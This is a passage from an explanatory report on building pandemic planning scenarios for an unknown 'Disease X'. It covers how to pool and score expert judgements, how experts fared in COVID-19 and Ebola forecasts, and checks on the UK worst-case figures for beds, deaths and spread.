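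Combining experts' ranges also needs care. Hemming and colleagues normally average the lower limits and the upper limits separately. If one expert expects Disease X to resemble influenza and gives a fatality ratio of 0.1% to 0.5%, while another expects it to resemble SARS and gives 5% to 15%, the averaged range is about 2.6% to 7.8%, which neither expert believes.

A linear pool avoids this by averaging the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, so the result has one peak near influenza and another near SARS. Hemming and colleagues like averaging the experts' limits because it is quick and easy to explain, but acknowledge that averaged limits performed poorly compared with pooled distributions in large tests. When the pool has two peaks, planners should write two scenarios.

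### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A linear pool can weight experts equally or give more weight to the better ones. In the classical model, analysts set the weights by how well experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not. These questions should come from the experts' own field and call for a reasoned estimate. A seed question for harbour fever might concern last winter's pneumonia admissions at a hospital that has not yet published them.

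For each question, an expert gives the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The first and last form a 90% interval, which should contain the true answer about nine times out of ten if the expert is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke calculate that, over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. A well-calibrated expert's intervals would contain only four of the ten answers about once in 7,000 tries.

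The full calibration score also takes account of where the answers fell. The three values divide the possible answers into four bands, with expected shares p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s is the share of the N true answers that fell in each band, the mismatch is

T = 2N × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s/p)

The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as T. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the expert whose intervals contained 4 of the 10 true answers had two in each middle band, and the six misses were split evenly between too high and too low, the score is about 0.002. If the true answer was above the interval in all six misses, the score is about 0.00003. An expert with one miss and nine hits split almost evenly between the middle bands scores about 0.7.

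Calibration alone would reward experts who gave uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score. The analyst takes a range that covers everyone's answers and the truth, then extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this range that one of the expert's bands occupies, the score for a question is

the sum over the four bands of p × ln(p/r)

averaged over all the questions. Suppose the range for a hospital stay is 0 to 40 days. An expert who gives 4, 8 and 17 days scores 0.83, and one who gives 6, 8 and 10 days scores 1.79.

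An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If the cautious expert had a calibration score of 0.7 and the confident one had 0.002, the cautious expert would get more than 99% of the weight, despite having half the information score. Colson and Cooke say this is typical, because information scores in a study usually vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled answer the best combined score on the seed questions.

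### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate on these tests. This is a strong reason to test experts before relying on their ranges.

It is harder to show that the weights improve the pooled answer. Cooke and a colleague compared methods in 45 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But they scored the answers by calibration multiplied by information, the same formula that set the weights, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises the comparison for favouring Cooke's method. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of 33 studies on such a test, so the advantage seems real but less consistent.

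Another weakness is the small number of seed questions. Bolger and Rowe argue that ten are too few to judge anyone's calibration. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts would take 1,546 judgements. Spotting an expert whose ranges contained the true answer to only 4 of 10 questions doesn't require such precision, but small differences in weight between reasonably good experts may be mostly due to luck.

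Seed questions also tend to resemble each other, but the standard score assumes that they are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the questions shared a cause. A test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a remaining correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number would carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

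Closely related seed questions are a serious problem for a pandemic panel. If an analyst took all ten questions from the first months of COVID-19, anyone who underestimated the spread of the virus would also have underestimated cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and would get a very poor score for one mistake. Taking questions from several diseases and countries would reduce the problem.

### Seven experts and a rare kingfisher

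A study of wildlife disease shows how an elicitation works with little data and a small panel. Conservationists wanted to release 20 zoo-bred sihek, a kingfisher from Guam that had died out in the wild, on Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, asked seven experts about seven disease hazards under three levels of biosecurity. They followed the IDEA protocol online but could not hold a formal training session.

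The experts gave a low value, a high value, a best guess and a confidence level for each question. They estimated, for example, the chance that a bird would be infected when released and how many birds the disease would then kill. A web application turned their answers into pictures of infected and dead birds as they typed. After the discussion and second round, the team fitted a curve to each expert's answers and averaged the curves with equal weights.

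In the pooled estimates, full biosecurity reduced the risk from West Nile virus by 65% but the risk from *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a common fungus, by only 11%. A manager could use that comparison even though the estimates were very uncertain.

The experts disagreed widely. Ewen and colleagues measured this by dividing the difference between two experts' best guesses by the average of the two. If one says 2% and the other 6%, the disagreement is 100%. Average disagreement ranged from about 94% to 151% across hazards. Discussion did little to reduce it: disagreement rose on nine questions, fell on seven and stayed the same on four. Ewen and colleagues concluded that the experts had different ideas of how the diseases behave and had not merely misread the questions. They accept that training might have helped, but do not think its absence was the main cause.

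Without data on released sihek, the team had no good basis for scoring the experts and decided against performance weights. Most planners for Disease X would be in the same position. Some questions also combined several steps, such as the chance that one infected bird would lead to an outbreak in other species, and Ewen and colleagues recommend splitting these up. A Disease X panel could estimate how many patients need hospital care and how long they stay, and planners could then calculate the number of beds.

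The conservationists went ahead with the release plan. Wide disagreement didn't prevent a decision, but it did show them how much they were risking.

### How experts did in real epidemics

COVID-19 was the largest test of expert judgement about a new disease. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Respondents estimated four numbers as of the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

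| By the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts' ranges that held it | Public's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

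The experts did much better than the public, including the quarter of the public who were best with numbers. But they were badly overconfident. Across the four outcomes, their 75% ranges contained the true value about 44% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be about twice as wide to contain it 75% of the time.

The survey has limits as a test of elicitation. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. The survey included no discussion or second round. Three of the four outcomes depend on one research team's estimate of the infection fatality ratio, so they aren't independent tests.

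*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of specialists in disease modelling, conducted in the United States between February and May 2020. Forty-one people took part, about 19 in a typical week, and the researchers combined their answers in a linear pool with equal weights. In mid-March, when the country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the pooled forecast put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. The recorded total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000.

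The pool's central estimates were too low in all five surveys that asked about the year's deaths, at between 150,000 and a little over 250,000. Its ranges contained the real total every time, partly because they were so wide, with lower ends from 6,000 to 118,000 and upper ends from 517,000 to 1.7 million. The first four forecasts of cases for the week ahead were also too low, by 51% on average, but the 90% ranges contained the true number in all 13 forecasts. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, but the evidence is weak, because perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would contain the true number 13 times out of 13 about a quarter of the time.

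Experts who are individually overconfident can still give usable estimates as a group. Unlike a consensus, a linear pool spreads probability over all their answers when they disagree, which partly makes up for individual ranges that are too narrow.

Pooling experts' estimates didn't help when they all lacked the same information. In early March, the American experts' estimates of total infections were 100 to 1,000 times lower than most later reconstructions, because they knew only about confirmed cases and hardly anyone was being tested. Models published at the time also underestimated infections. Planners should expect similar underestimates at the start of Disease X, when a large share of infections may also be undetected.

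The American panel also answered the kind of conditional questions that scenario projections require. It estimated future cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington state with and without looser restrictions. The pooled estimates were wrong by 5% to 23% for the condition closer to actual policy, and by 54% to 76% for the other. The researchers had to judge which condition was closer, and Washington's policy was in between because the state reopened 25 of its 39 counties.

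Experts can overestimate as well as underestimate the size of an outbreak. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019 and 2020. Each month they estimated how many cases particular health zones would have. In December, they gave Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases, but it had none. In January, they gave Beni a 0% chance of 20 or more, but it had 22.

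Part of the second error may come from the method. The experts placed 20 chips, each worth 5%, on a row of possible outcomes, so someone who thought a large outbreak was 1% likely had to choose between 0% and 5%. Planners asking about rare events need a finer scale, such as chances in 1,000. Overall, the experts' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as those of two mathematical models, although the models were better at ranking zones by risk.

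The largest exercise on rarer events is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It covered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants went through four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Some were specialists in the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

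The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. This is a reason to include good forecasters on a pandemic panel, even if they know little virology. It is much weaker evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe, because the long-term questions remain open.

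Specialists and superforecasters were both poor at anticipating rapid change. The clearest example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is progress in artificial intelligence. Specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. As in the early COVID-19 surveys, people who expected conditions to stay much the same were slow to accept fast growth.

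### Does skill on known questions carry over to Disease X?

Critics of performance weighting can argue that a high score on known questions is weak evidence of how well an expert will judge an event unlike any before it. An epidemiologist might give excellent ranges for next winter's influenza because they can check their estimates every year, but nobody gets that kind of practice with new pandemics. Experts who do well on questions about familiar diseases may also be the most inclined to expect a new disease to behave like them. Soares and colleagues similarly warn that performance weights can favour people who are well informed but biased.

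Some evidence supports the critics. The American experts' accuracy varied from one survey to the next, so weighting them by past performance did not significantly improve the pooled forecasts. Those surveys covered a single disease over three months, and using past scores to predict experts' accuracy on an unknown disease would be much harder.

Cooke's supporters can reply that the test measures how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge, and that this skill may carry over to new subjects better than factual knowledge does. If an expert's ranges contain only 4 of 10 true answers in their own field, planners have no reason to trust that expert's 90% range for Disease X. Hemming and colleagues, whose protocol does not require a test, still think that careful test questions are the best check available when nobody can verify the real answers. They also cite forecasting tournaments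 in which past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable participants. This reply holds only if the test questions are similar enough to the questions about Disease X. The 26 wins out of 33 have the same limitation, because the questions that analysts held back came from the same sets as the ones they used for scoring.

Analysts could make the test more relevant by showing experts the first few weeks of data from a little-known outbreak, with the name removed, and asking what happened next. This would test how well experts judge a new disease from thin evidence, which is the skill planners need. But it would be difficult to find enough outbreaks that specialists wouldn't recognise.

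Experts' past accuracy is a much better guide for some parts of a scenario than for others. Intensive care doctors have seen many kinds of severe pneumonia, so their accuracy in estimating hospital stays for known diseases is probably some guide to how well they would do for a new respiratory one. It is almost no guide to how well they can judge whether the next pandemic will spread through mosquitoes. Planners could weight experts by their past accuracy for questions like hospital stays, weight them equally for questions like the route of transmission, and compare the results of both methods wherever they are unsure.

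Testing experts on questions with known answers is better at identifying poor judges than at ranking good ones. For Disease X, a sensible rule would be to set a low pass mark, drop or retrain anyone who falls well below it, and give everyone else equal weight. If the correct answers fell outside the panel's ranges too often, the planner would also widen the pooled range.

The final check on experts' estimates is possible only once the disease appears. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for trials of treatments for rare diseases, recommends comparing the estimates with the data when the data become available, and deciding in advance what to do if the two conflict. A health ministry could do the same by writing down, next to each estimate, which early measurement would replace it and how far off the estimate must be before the plan changes. For the share of harbour fever patients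 who need hospital care, that measurement might be the first survey that also counts people who were ill at home.

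## Assembling the numbers into a scenario

Planners must combine values from past outbreaks, fitted curves and experts into one scenario and check that all the values could be true at once. Britain's reasonable worst case for a pandemic is a useful example because the UK Cabinet Office publishes its main figures and ministers also use it to plan for Disease X.

Analysts at UKHSA, which adapted the scenario for its own assessment, begin by listing drivers and assumptions. Drivers are the forces that shape the outcome, such as how the disease behaves, how people respond and what medicine can do. Assumptions are judgements about how each driver would develop over the next five years in a high-impact version of the event. For example, "half the population falls ill" is an assumption about how the disease behaves.

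### From assumptions to totals

Four assumptions and a population of 67 million produce the main totals.

| Outcome | Assumption | Share of whom? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ill | 50% | Everyone | 33.5 million |
| Needs hospital care | 4% | People who fall ill | 1.34 million |
| Needs critical care | 25% | Hospital patients | 335,000 |
| Dies | 2.5% | People who fall ill | About 840,000 |

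As with harbour fever, each percentage applies only to the group in the third column.

The percentages come from influenza. The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling chose 50% as a reasonable upper limit because records suggest that the 1889 pandemic made 35–50% of people in Britain ill. The group's fatality ratio of 2.5% is slightly above its 2% estimate for 1918. According to the assessment released in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), officials later widened the scenario from influenza to any pandemic. They kept the same percentages, so Britain's planning figures for an unknown disease are still those of a very bad influenza pandemic.

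The modelling group gave each percentage as an upper limit, and a scenario that combines several upper limits is less likely than any one of them. If a pandemic had a one-in-ten chance of reaching each of the limits for illness, hospital care and death independently, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching all three. But the three are probably related. A virus that puts more people in hospital will also kill more people, while a deadlier virus may frighten people into staying at home, so fewer catch it. Even the combined scenario is not the worst possible. The Cabinet Office accepted in its *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) that a new virus could be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and so cause a significantly more serious pandemic.

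The scenario's 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million hospital patients imply either a very high death rate in hospital or many deaths elsewhere. If everyone who died did so in hospital, 63% of patients would die there. In March 2020, advisers assumed that 12% of hospital patients with COVID-19 would die, according to *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020), a table compiled by the secretariat of SAGE, the government's emergency scientific advisory group. If 12% of the 1.34 million died, hospitals would see about 160,000 deaths, and the other 680,000 people would die at home or in care homes. They would need home carers, pain relief and people to collect their bodies, and a planner looking only at the hospital total would miss these needs.

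### Checking the totals against the spread

The next step is to check whether a virus could make half the population ill in a single wave, using the same formula as for harbour fever. This is the final-size equation, z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), where z is the share of people who catch the virus. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives it in a few steps. Each infected person passes the virus on R0 times on average, so the epidemic contains R0 × z transmissions for every member of the population. If these are spread at random across the population, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−R0 × z). This chance must equal 1 − z, the share of people who escape infection.

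The worst case gives the share of people who fall ill, but the equation uses the share who catch the virus, so the planner also has to assume what share of infections cause symptoms. If two thirds do, 75% of people must catch the virus for 50% to fall ill. Rearranging the equation gives R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z, which is about 1.85 when z = 0.75. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Infections that cause symptoms | People who must catch the virus | R0 needed |
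|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 67% | 75% | 1.85 |
| 60% | 83% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 91% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 100% | No finite value |
| 33% | 150% | Impossible |

If only half of infections cause symptoms, everyone would have to catch the virus for half the population to fall ill. No finite R0 can produce that in one wave, because a few people always escape infection. The modelling group thought that between one third and two thirds of infected people fall ill, so the lower half of its range cannot produce its worst case in a single wave. Its expectation that up to 80–85% of people would catch the virus does fit the worst case, and implies that about 60% of infections cause symptoms and that R0 is between 2.0 and 2.2. These R0 values are slightly too low, because the equation tends to overestimate how many people catch a virus.

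The share of infected people who have symptoms is hard to pin down even for influenza. Furuya-Kanamori, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Heterogeneous and Dynamic Prevalence of Asymptomatic Influenza Virus Infections*, found extreme variation both within and between types of the virus. The difficulty is partly in deciding who counts as ill. Biddle, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptomatic and mildly symptomatic influenza virus infections by season*, followed people who lived with an influenza patient in the United States. Among the 426 who caught the virus and met the study's criteria, 8% had no symptoms and 62% had the combination of symptoms that doctors call influenza-like illness. The British worst case needs an R0 of only about 1.4 if "ill" means having any symptom, but about 2.0 if it means having influenza-like illness.

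With reinfection, total infections can exceed one per person. Suppose that half of infections cause symptoms, two waves arrive a year apart, and everyone's immunity fades in between. With an R0 of about 1.5, each wave infects 59% of people and makes 29% ill, and by the end half the population has been ill at least once. Without reinfection, a second wave can infect only people who escaped the first, so total infections cannot exceed 100% of the population.

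When people can be reinfected, scenario builders also have to decide whether to count people or illnesses. In the two-wave example, 33.5 million people fall ill, nearly 6 million of them twice, for a total of 39 million illnesses. Applying the 4% hospital share to illnesses rather than people gives 1.57 million admissions instead of 1.34 million.

The check covers only spread. According to *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, the final-size equation does not include the shares of patients who need hospital or intensive care. A planner can therefore change a scenario's severity without redoing the check, but a scenario that passes could still have an absurd death toll.

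### From totals to a timeline

A hospital needs to know how many patients will arrive in the worst week, which the totals do not show. The simplest way to estimate this is the susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model, which divides the population into people who can still catch the virus, people who can pass it on, and people who have recovered and are immune. Each day, infectious people infect others at a rate that falls as fewer susceptible people remain, and some infectious people recover.

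The model needs an R0, an average infectious period and a starting number of infections. Take the R0 of 1.85 from the check, four days as for harbour fever, and 1,000 infectious people scattered around the country. Infections at first double about every three days. The number of infectious people stops rising when each of them infects exactly one other, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, or 54%. Dividing the model's equation for infectious people by its equation for susceptible people removes time from the problem, as in *Mathematical modeling in perspective of vector-borne viral infections*, and the solution gives the height of the peak:

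largest infectious share = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

For an R0 of 1.85 this is 12.7%, or 8.5 million people infectious at the same time. New infections peak about 47 days after the start. This timing is reasonable, since the modelling group's review of more detailed simulations put the British peak about 50 days after influenza arrives. However, the timing is sensitive to how many people are infectious at the start, and beginning with 100 delays the peak by about 11 days.

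The simple model errs mainly by making the wave too narrow. It puts 32% of all cases in the worst week, whereas the modelling group's national profile has about 22% in each of two peak weeks. This is because the model treats 67 million people as a single population, while real towns peak at different times. The group expected some local epidemics to be up to 50% more sharply peaked than the national one, which would put up to 33% of cases in the worst week. The simple model is therefore a fair guide to a town with a sharp peak, but it overstates the peak for a whole country.

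The modelling group also supplied the lengths of stay needed to turn admissions into occupied beds, which are six days on average and ten days for patients in intensive care. The table applies these to the 1.34 million hospital patients and assumes that the quarter who need critical care spend all ten days in it. The third row uses the flatter wave that SAGE's secretariat drew for COVID-19 in March 2020. The last row splits the patients evenly between three waves, the highest number of waves given in *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020).

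| Shape of the epidemic | Cases in the worst week | Admissions that week | Ordinary beds at peak | Critical care beds at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, one wave | 32% | 420,000 | 275,000 | 146,000 |
| Modelling group's profile, one wave | 22% | 295,000 | 190,000 | 105,000 |
| SAGE's profile, one wave | 19% | 250,000 | 160,000 | 87,000 |
| Modelling group's profile, three equal waves | 7% | 98,000 | 63,000 | 35,000 |

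These figures are for demand. The modelling group wrote that a quarter of patients could need intensive care "if the capacity existed". If Britain could free beds at the same rate as the harbour fever country, 5,000 for every 10 million people, it would have 33,500 beds of all kinds. With the modelling group's profile, a single wave would need 295,000 beds, almost nine times as many. Each of three equal waves would need 98,000, about three times as many.

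In this example the hospitals fail whichever curve the planner picks, so severity matters more than the shape of the curve, as it did for harbour fever. If a quarter of patients still needed critical care, 33,500 beds would be enough for a single wave only when no more than about 0.45% of ill people needed hospital, a ninth of the official assumption. With three waves, the limit is about 1.4%.

Which shape is worst also depends on what is being planned for. The modelling group treated a single wave as the worst case for peak demand, but a series of smaller waves would be worse for schools, businesses and hospitals working through postponed operations. The published versions of the scenario do not fix the shape. The Cabinet Office allows for single or multiple waves and an emergency lasting at least nine months, while UKHSA describes multiple waves over two years. Users who need a weekly figure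 must therefore choose a shape and should record their choice.

### What the totals leave out

**Staff absence.** The pandemic also reduces the number of people available to run services. The modelling group expected illness to keep 17% of workers at home at the peak, a figure that follows from its other assumptions. About 11% of the population become ill in each peak week. Up to a quarter of them develop complications and miss ten working days on average, while the rest miss seven. The overall average is 1.55 working weeks, and 11% multiplied by 1.55 is 17%. Caring for sick children raises absence to 20%, and closing schools could raise it to 30–35%, although the group thought this might be an overestimate. If the number of usable beds falls in proportion to staff, a 20% absence rate would cut the 33,500 free beds to about 27,000 in the weeks when demand peaked.

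A national average absence rate is also too low for small teams, because two or three people can easily fall ill together. The group advised units of 5 to 15 staff to plan for 30–35% absence.

**Behaviour and control measures.** The Cabinet Office does not assume that changes in behaviour or government measures reduce the spread. Even modest changes would greatly alter the result. If everyone in the simple model cut their contacts by 20% throughout the epidemic, the reproduction number would fall from 1.85 to 1.48. The number of people who fall ill would drop by about a quarter, to 25 million, and the highest daily number of new infections by more than half. The modelling group's review shows a similar pattern for school closures, which might cut the peak by up to 50% but total cases by only 10–20%.

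The benefit lasts only as long as the measures do. In some American cities in 1918, a combination of early measures probably brought the reproduction number below 1, and a second wave followed when officials relaxed them. To prevent infections permanently, a government has to keep the measures in place until it has a vaccine or another way to protect people.

**Vaccine timing.** For influenza, the modelling group expected the first doses four to six months after the start of a pandemic, and large quantities after eight to twelve months. A 15-week wave would be over before the first doses arrived. Even a vaccine that arrived in three months would be too late if nobody slowed the virus, because in the simple model more than 99% of the infections have happened by day 90. But if people cut their contacts by 35%, which brings the reproduction number down to 1.2, only about 530,000 people, under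 1% of the population, catch the virus in those 90 days, and the vaccine could then protect nearly everyone. Planners should therefore consider vaccine speed and control measures together, because each achieves much less without the other.

**Economic and school losses.** UKHSA adds a cost of £1.9 trillion, about £28,000 for each person in the country, along with 95 million lost working days and 270 million lost school days. These last two figures seem to rest on different assumptions. If the country has about 10 million schoolchildren and half of them miss seven days through illness, they lose 35 million days, so the other 235 million presumably come from closed schools. The scenario therefore seems to include the school days lost to closures but none of the benefit of closing schools, which makes sense if officials assume that governments will try such measures without success.

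The total for working days looks low by comparison. If half the population works and half of those workers miss seven days each, they lose about 117 million days, not counting time off to look after children. UKHSA may have assumed shorter absences, or that many parents would work from home. Anyone using the two totals together, for example to decide whether schools should close, would need to know which assumption it made.

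### A scenario with controls and a vaccine

UKHSA's novel coronavirus scenario is mitigated, meaning that the response reduces the harm. A virus about as severe and transmissible as the COVID-19 virus reaches a population without immunity. Britain has a very large wave, hospitals postpone non-essential surgery, and a vaccine takes about three months to develop and begin rolling out. Testing, control measures and vaccination eventually slow the spread, and cases fall significantly after six months. The first year has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths.

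| | Influenza worst case | Novel coronavirus worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Control measures | No success assumed | Reduce the spread after a delay |
| Vaccine | No effect assumed | Rollout begins after about three months |
| Period | Two years | First year |
| People counted | 33.5 million with symptoms | 10 million with confirmed infections |
| Deaths | About 840,000 | 100,000 |

The last row doesn't show how many lives a good response saves, because the two scenarios differ in the virus, the response, the period and the way of counting, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each. A rough calculation can separate the number of infections from how deadly each one is. If 75% of people catch the influenza virus, 50 million are infected and 1.7% of them die. If tests find every coronavirus infection, 10 million are infected and 1% die, so influenza has five times as many infections,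 and each is 1.7 times as deadly. If tests find only half of the coronavirus infections, influenza has 2.5 times as many, and each is 3.3 times as deadly. Whether the response or the virus explains most of the gap therefore depends on the share of infections that testing finds.

A fairer comparison would run each virus with and without a response. If a coronavirus that killed 1% of the people it infected spread as widely as influenza does in the worst case, it would kill about 500,000 people in Britain, so controls and a vaccine would save roughly 400,000 lives. This estimate is high, because counting undetected infections would lower the 1% fatality rate. The government publishes neither a coronavirus scenario without controls nor an influenza scenario with them.

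Planners need both kinds of scenario because they call for different resources. The unmitigated case shows the size of the problem before anyone acts and gives an upper estimate for hospital beds and mortuaries. It does not show how many contact tracers or tests to provide, or how to support people whose workplaces close, because it assumes that none of these measures succeeds. Those are the main costs in the mitigated case. The mitigated case may be too optimistic, since its death toll depends on having a vaccine within three months, and a vaccine for a virus from an unfamiliar family may take longer.

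Britain also has a scenario in which containment works. In the Cabinet Office's *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease*, a new respiratory virus causes up to 2,000 cases, kills up to a quarter of the patients and leaves up to 200,000 contacts to trace, or 100 for each case. Containment is possible partly because patients have visible symptoms by the time they become infectious. If harbour fever spread before people felt ill, planners would have to replace this scenario with one of the pandemic scenarios.

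### Scoring impact, likelihood and confidence

Officials score each finished scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, so that ministers can compare a pandemic with a flood or a power cut. The table shows the likelihood bands, which the National Risk Register and UKHSA's assessment share, beside two of UKHSA's impact measures. A scenario can have different scores on the two impact measures.

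| Score | Chance in five years | Deaths | Days of critical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 0–40 | 0–99 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 41–200 | 100–999 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 201–1,000 | 1,000–9,999 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1,001–5,000 | 10,000–99,999 |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 5,000 | 100,000 or more |

Each likelihood band is five times the one before, which lets officials plot common and very rare events on the same chart. The top impact band has no upper limit, so pandemics of very different severity can get the same score. UKHSA's influenza and coronavirus scenarios both score 5 for deaths, although the influenza scenario has eight times as many. If the bands continued, each five times the last, the coronavirus scenario would score 6 and the influenza scenario 8. The influenza patients would also need 3.35 million days of critical care, 33 times the threshold for a score of 5. Better preparation could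 halve the deaths in the influenza scenario without changing its score for deaths.

Overall impact combines many such measures. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) groups them into seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. In the assessment that the Inquiry released, the pandemic scored 103 out of 145 points and the contained outbreak scored 48. The pandemic scored the maximum 5 in six dimensions and 0 for the environment, but its overall impact was still 5. UKHSA instead averages its scores, so a low score on one measure lowers the overall result, and the two assessments can rate the same scenario slightly differently.

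Likelihood is harder to interpret. The UK government gives a Disease X pandemic a 5–25% chance in five years and attaches that chance to a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. The scenario's 840,000 deaths are 1.25% of the population. On the simulated exceedance curve of Madhav and colleagues, a pandemic that kills that share of humanity has a return period of about 160 years, or a 3% chance in five years, which would lower the likelihood score from 4 to 3. Britain could differ from the world average, and the curve leaves out unknown pathogens, so 3% may be too low. But the published band looks more like the chance of any serious pandemic than of one this deadly. Planners could avoid this confusion by giving two figures, one for a pandemic of any size and one for a pandemic at least as bad as the worst case.

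UKHSA shows its confidence in each score with arrows on the chart. A high-confidence score has no arrow, a moderate-confidence score has an arrow that extends one band, and a low-confidence score has an arrow that extends two. Assessors judge confidence by the quality of the evidence, how well they understand their assumptions and how quickly the risk could change. A likelihood score of 3 with low confidence in both directions would cover the entire scale, from under 0.2% to over 25%. That range accurately reflects the uncertainty about Disease X, but a minister could not use it to rank Disease X against other risks.

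The arrows also describe only the scores. The 4% hospital share has no range, although the number of beds depends directly on it and a wrong value might not change any score. A plausible range for each assumption, with the number of beds at each end, could be more useful to planners.

Outside experts contribute at several points. SPI-M (2026), as the modelling group now calls itself, advises on the epidemiological scenarios that formal plans might be based on but does not set policy. UKHSA's analysts first consulted specialists individually or in small groups, then held review phases in which experts compared the risks with each other. For the National Risk Register, people from industry, charities and universities join government specialists on review panels, where they add evidence, point out uncertainties and help resolve inconsistent impact scores.

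This process is good at finding mistakes in a draft, but less good at showing what the experts would have said without one. Officials could reduce anchoring by asking a few panel members for their own range before sending them the draft, as in the IDEA protocol. If the answers for the hospital share ran from 1% to 10%, the single-wave peak would be between 74,000 and 740,000 beds, and the panel would have good reason to question the 4%.

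## Testing the scenario when there is no event to compare it with

A panel that doubts the 4% hospital share is testing one number. Planners can also test the whole scenario before any outbreak. They can check whether its numbers are consistent with each other and with what doctors know about disease, and how much the result depends on each assumption. They can check whether independent models agree and whether the same method would have covered unexpected emergencies in the past.

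### Consistency and known biology

To test consistency, someone who did not build the scenario recalculates every total from the stated assumptions, then looks for pairs of values that cannot both be true, as in the final-size check on spread. The scenario passes if every total matches, apart from rounding, and no pair conflicts.

The checker can also change one condition, hold everything else fixed and see whether the results move in a sensible direction. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) applies this test to epidemic simulators written by an AI system. It keeps each simulator's fitted parameters and varies only the vaccination strategy and the virus's ability to escape immunity. Infections, hospital admissions and deaths shifted as an epidemiologist would expect. This test catches only gross errors, because a simulator can pass whether vaccination prevents 1% of deaths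 or half of them.

To test the biology, the builders write down the lowest and highest values doctors have measured for each quantity in diseases that spread the same way. A scenario's value passes if it falls within that range, or if the builders can describe a mechanism that would take it outside. The builders also need to check that the values are possible together. For example, a disease that kills within three days of infection cannot average ten days between one infection and the next, unless people catch it from the dead, as some do with Ebola.

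A strict version of this test would reject the surprising scenarios that planners most need. In 1980, an infection that spreads silently for years and then kills nearly everyone who has it would have looked far-fetched, yet HIV was already spreading. When a scenario fails the test, planners should discuss it rather than automatically delete it.

A simple scorecard helps planners carry out such checks honestly. *PLANES*, a method for judging whether epidemic data or forecasts look believable, combines seven yes/no checks into a score, weighting them equally unless the user changes the weights. Its developers tried it on forecasts of influenza admissions in the United States. Planners for Disease X could copy the format but would have to write their own questions.

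### Changing the assumptions

A sensitivity test checks whether the scenario's main conclusion still holds when an assumption changes. In the harbour fever worst case, 24,000 patients arrive in the busiest week and the hospitals have 5,000 free beds. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Worst case | Low value | Patients in busiest week | High value | Patients in busiest week |
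|---|---|---|---|---|---|
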